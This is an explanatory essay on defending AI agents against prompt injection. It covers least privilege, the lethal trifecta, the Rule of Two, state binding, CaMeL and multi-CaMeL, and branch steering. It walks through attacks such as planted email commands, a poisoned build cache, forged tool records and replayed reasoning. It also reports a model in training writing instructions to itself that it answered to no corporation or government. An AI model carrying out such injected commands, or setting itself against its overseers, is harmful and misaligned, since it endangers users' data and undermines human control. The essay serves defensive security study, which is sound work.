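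Some rules are also hard to state in a form that software can check. Siu and colleagues list four properties of a secure action. Information must flow only where permissions allow, instructions must come from authenticated sources, the agent's task must be one the user authorised, and each action must serve that task. Ordinary access controls can check the flow of information. Checking the source of an instruction is harder, because software has to work out which part of the context led the model to act. The last two require a judgement about purpose, usually made by another model.

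### Can anyone check a model on every input?

No test can cover every text an attacker might write. None of 720 injections worked against Claude models in Auto Mode, but that result was consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, even if the attempts were independent. The test also did not measure resistance to other kinds of attack, such as the booby-trapped download that Rehberger designed soon afterwards.

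A model might resist every possible injection, but its developer could not prove it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector with a 99 per cent score is a failure in security, because attackers look for the other 1 per cent. That standard is too strict where mistakes do little harm. A spam filter can be useful at 99 per cent, but an agent that can empty a bank account needs a stronger defence.

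### Least privilege

Developers can limit what a model is able to do even though they can't guarantee its behaviour. Least privilege is the long-standing principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf it is acting.

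According to Willison, hackers asked Meta's support chatbot to link a new email address to someone else's Instagram account, and it did. The chatbot could take a user through the whole account recovery process. Software should have confirmed that the person asking owned the account, regardless of how they worded the request.

In the NCSC's advice, David C assumes that an attacker may control any tool the model can call. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that restrict actions, and endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, after opening a stranger's email, an assistant would have only the privileges its maker would give that stranger.

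This rule would stop the email assistant from forwarding private messages, but also from confirming the delivery date, because a supplier has no right to send mail from the user's account. The user would have to approve the confirmation or send it from a separate session.

David C also recommends logging tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and failed calls may reveal the early ones. He warns against filtering for known phrases, which an attacker can always reword, and against products that claim to stop injection entirely. He suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

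Privileges can also leak through components that an agent shares with other processes. The makers of Cline, a coding tool, used an agent to sort public bug reports and kept their publishing passwords away from it. But the agent's working files went into a cache that the release process also used. A researcher showed that an injection in a bug report could plant code in the cache and steal the passwords. Willison reports that the makers were slow to respond and that an attacker used the flaw to publish a version of Cline that installed extra software on users' machines.

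### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is a simpler test that covers only data theft. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison considers the third the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting the requests ChatGPT can send to outside sites. OpenAI states that the mode doesn't keep injections out of the content ChatGPT reads, so a planted command could still distort an answer. Because the mode removes some functions, Dane Stuckey, the company's head of security, recommends it for people at higher risk.

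Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of damage. Until developers can reliably detect injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Because C includes changing things, the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments, even if it sends no data out. An agent that needs all three properties has to be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

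The email assistant has all three. Its maker could give up A by letting it read only emails from trusted senders, though a trusted sender might forward a stranger's text. Giving up B would mean running it without access to the real mailbox, which is practical only for testing. The most practical choice for this product is to restrict C, by letting the assistant send email only to trusted recipients or only after the user has checked the draft.

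An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A command it picked up online could still influence how it reads those files, but the agent could not send their contents out.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists several problems it doesn't prevent, including false statements in the agent's answers and users approving warnings without reading them.

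### Binding stored state

Limits on tools don't help if an attacker can replace the record that the model continues from. The attacks on sealed reasoning showed that encryption can prove that a provider created a piece of text without proving that it belongs in the current conversation. State binding adds that proof by having the server tie each stored item to a user, a session and a model, and reject it anywhere else.

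Binding, like the repairs proposed for sealed reasoning, makes it harder to shorten conversations or switch models. Panfilov and colleagues add that the server could watch for accounts that submit the same item in many sessions, and cancel misused items. A provider can avoid the problem by deleting the reasoning after each turn, but the model then loses its earlier work.

The same approach works for other records. In Akamai's travel-booking example, an attacker submits a false payment record under the payment tool's label. This attack would fail if the server accepted only tool results it had signed for that customer and session.

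Binding establishes where a record came from, but not whether its contents are safe. Willison describes a case OpenAI found in training, in which a model summarised its own work to save space and added instructions telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. The summary came from the right session and model, so it would have passed a binding check. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, and a later summary omitted the instructions.

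### How CaMeL would run the email assistant

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes CaMeL, which aims to let an agent use untrusted data without that data determining the agent's actions. CaMeL builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern of 2023, in which a privileged model plans the work from the user's request and has no access to untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

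Suppose the user again asks the email assistant to find out when a supplier will deliver and to confirm the date. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the system opens any email. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and records the source of every value.

| Step in the program | What carries it out | Source recorded for the result |
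|---|---|---|
| Search for the supplier's emails | Mailbox tool | Whoever sent the emails |
| Find the delivery date in them | Quarantined model | Whoever sent the emails |
| Find the supplier's address in them | Quarantined model | Whoever sent the emails |
| Send a confirmation of the date to that address | Email tool, if the rules allow it | None needed |

If one of the emails contains a command to forward the user's invoices, the command may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't call a tool or add a step to the program. It can only return a wrong date or address. The command can't affect the privileged model, which never receives it.

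A wrong address would defeat the Dual LLM pattern, since the confirmation would go to the attacker. The CaMeL paper identified this flaw. Willison explains that CaMeL's interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it came from an email. A rule lets the email tool send only to trusted recipients, and if the address isn't among them, the software asks the user. The program could avoid the question by taking the address from the user's contacts.

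These marks, called capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data. If an injection got the quarantined model to return bank details from another email instead of a date, a rule could stop the email tool from sending those details to a supplier not allowed to see them. Like Hardy's capabilities, the marks attach permission to the thing being used.

Part of this guarantee holds without any rules, because untrusted text can't introduce a new action when the program comes only from trusted text. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. It also partly solves Siu and colleagues' problem of finding which text led to an action, since the plan can only have come from the privileged model's input.

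### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that in the original results CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while keeping comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but show greater drawbacks.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers adapted CaMeL's published code to their own test setup, which may have affected its performance. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues revised their injections to get past ten defences. They found that CaMeL was the most effective overall, but that it also caused the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of five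 models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters and prompts.

Much of CaMeL's difficulty comes from having to plan in advance. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result and then decide how to use it, whereas CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for a result it will never see. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that every tool description had to specify exactly what format the tool returns. If the supplier's email gives no date but links to a delivery page, a plan that didn't anticipate this will fail.

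CaMeL reduces task completion less when the planner is better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-agent systems on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In a security test on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Most of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. Newer models may still need CaMeL, because the attacks were fixed in advance and an attacker could adapt them.

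### How the guarantee can fail between agents

The remaining 0.2 per cent came from a gap between agents. In one demonstration, a user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An orchestrator gets the records from a database agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. An attacker has hidden a command in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator treat the command as data, but the orchestrator pastes the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treats the whole request as coming from its user and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

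The system as a whole lost CaMeL's guarantee even though each agent kept it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such system of two or more agents if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely pass on what they receive. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and the values that came from tools. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instruction, and the values travel separately with a record of their sources. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack in the test succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and it lowered the two strongest models' completion rate on the maintenance tasks by less than one further percentage point.

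### False data inside a permitted plan

Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the values and choices within a plan. The email assistant's program processes a false delivery date just as it would a true one, and the user confirms the wrong day. The interpreter tracks who sent the date but can't verify that it is correct. As in the refund cases, software can prevent this error only if it can take the value from a trusted record.

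Plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen have many more places where false data can do harm. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write complete plans for such tasks without seeing the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Agents following these plans kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of ordinary agents using leading models.

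Many of these plans include a branch for closing cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it and goes to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because false data sends the agent down a branch that the plan already permits.

Rules about clicks are hard to write because the same click can close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) tests two checks, comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each reading, and presents attacks that exploit weaknesses in both. It also proposes a defence called COBRA, which sets limits in advance on the web requests and tool calls that each branch may make. Rules about requests are easier to specify because a request to a named site has a clearer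 meaning than a click.

### Tasks that require obeying a document

Separating planning from untrusted data works only if the user's request contains enough information for a plan. When a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent has to take its actions from the list. Ma and colleagues tested fixed attacks on an undefended agent based on GPT-4o mini. The attacks succeeded 43.3 per cent of the time when the user specified everything, 63.9 per cent when a document supplied details such as an amount, and 87.5 per cent when the document supplied the action itself, as a to-do list does.

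Three defences that restrict the agent's actions kept attack success at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request: Progent, DRIFT and ROPE (which comes from some of the same researchers). But on many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read information. An agent restricted in this way can't follow a malicious item on the to-do list, but it also can't carry out a genuine one that changes anything.

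Coding agents face this problem whenever they follow a project's setup instructions. Willison gives the example of instructions to fetch files with a helper program that secretly steals data. The step looks normal and the user asked the agent to set up the project, so he doubts that any version of Auto Mode could catch it. Running the agent in an isolated environment with no secrets in it would limit the damage even if the attack went undetected.

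*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this trade-off. They deliberately design agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks. That limit is often acceptable for an agent that only handles refunds, but people buy general assistants to handle tasks that nobody planned for.

### Users who approve everything

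Many of these defences rely on the user to decide when a rule doesn't settle the case. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers, replacing one routine approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused. Anthropic calculated that Auto Mode would have blocked 89 per cent of the commands.

Anthropic had a stake in that comparison, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own computers. Even so, a safeguard that most people click through can't support a guarantee. Auto Mode did much better, but it relies on a trained classifier and would still have missed 11 per cent.

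CaMeL asks users for approval less often because it interrupts them only when a value's source breaks a rule. However, somebody has to write and maintain those rules. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving requests. If the rules are too strict, the requests become so frequent that users stop reading them.

### When the text itself does the harm

The premise that harm requires an action holds for attacks that forward emails or steal payments, but not for many jailbreaks. If a user wants instructions for building a weapon, the reply itself is harmful, and the only action left to block is showing it. To decide whether to block it, software has to judge what the text means. In practice it uses a classifier, which is another learned model and can make mistakes.

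Software can restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but this doesn't stop an approved user from jailbreaking it. Isolation can contain a model that runs hacking tools itself, but it can't stop a user from copying the model's code to another computer.

An injection can also cause harm through the text an assistant writes. If it makes the assistant leave a deadline out of a summary, the assistant has taken no action that a rule could forbid. The Rule of Two permits this assistant, and CaMeL would deliver the incomplete summary as planned.

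### Which defence suits which attack

The claim about architectural flaws is therefore true only in a narrower form. Software can guarantee that a particular action never happens without a particular permission, whatever text the model reads. This guarantee also covers many policy flaws, because it makes their consequences impossible. It doesn't cover harm that nobody can describe as a forbidden action.

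In the table, "can stop" assumes that developers have written the rule correctly and left no other route open.

| Attack | Can stop it | Only lowers its rate | Does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for forbidden text | Nothing known | Refusal training, classifiers | CaMeL, Rule of Two |
| User overrides the operator's instructions | Checking the user's permissions before each action | Instruction-hierarchy training | CaMeL, which trusts the user |
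| Planted command for a new action | CaMeL, or removing the tool | Instruction-hierarchy training, semantic overlays | State binding |
| False data in a permitted action | Taking the value from a trusted record | Detectors, a second model's check | Control-flow integrity |
| Planted command passed between agents | Multi-CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent separately | State binding |
| Request forged by other software | Checking what sent the request | User approval | Retraining the model |
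| Reasoning replayed from another conversation | State binding | Monitoring for repeated use | Filters that read only visible text |
| False memory | Limiting each memory to its source's authority | Training, user approval | State binding |
| Decoder that suppresses refusals | Always permitting a refusal, which leaves ordinary jailbreaks | Refusal training | Least privilege |

State binding doesn't help against a false memory because the memory is in the right user's account and the right agent saved it.
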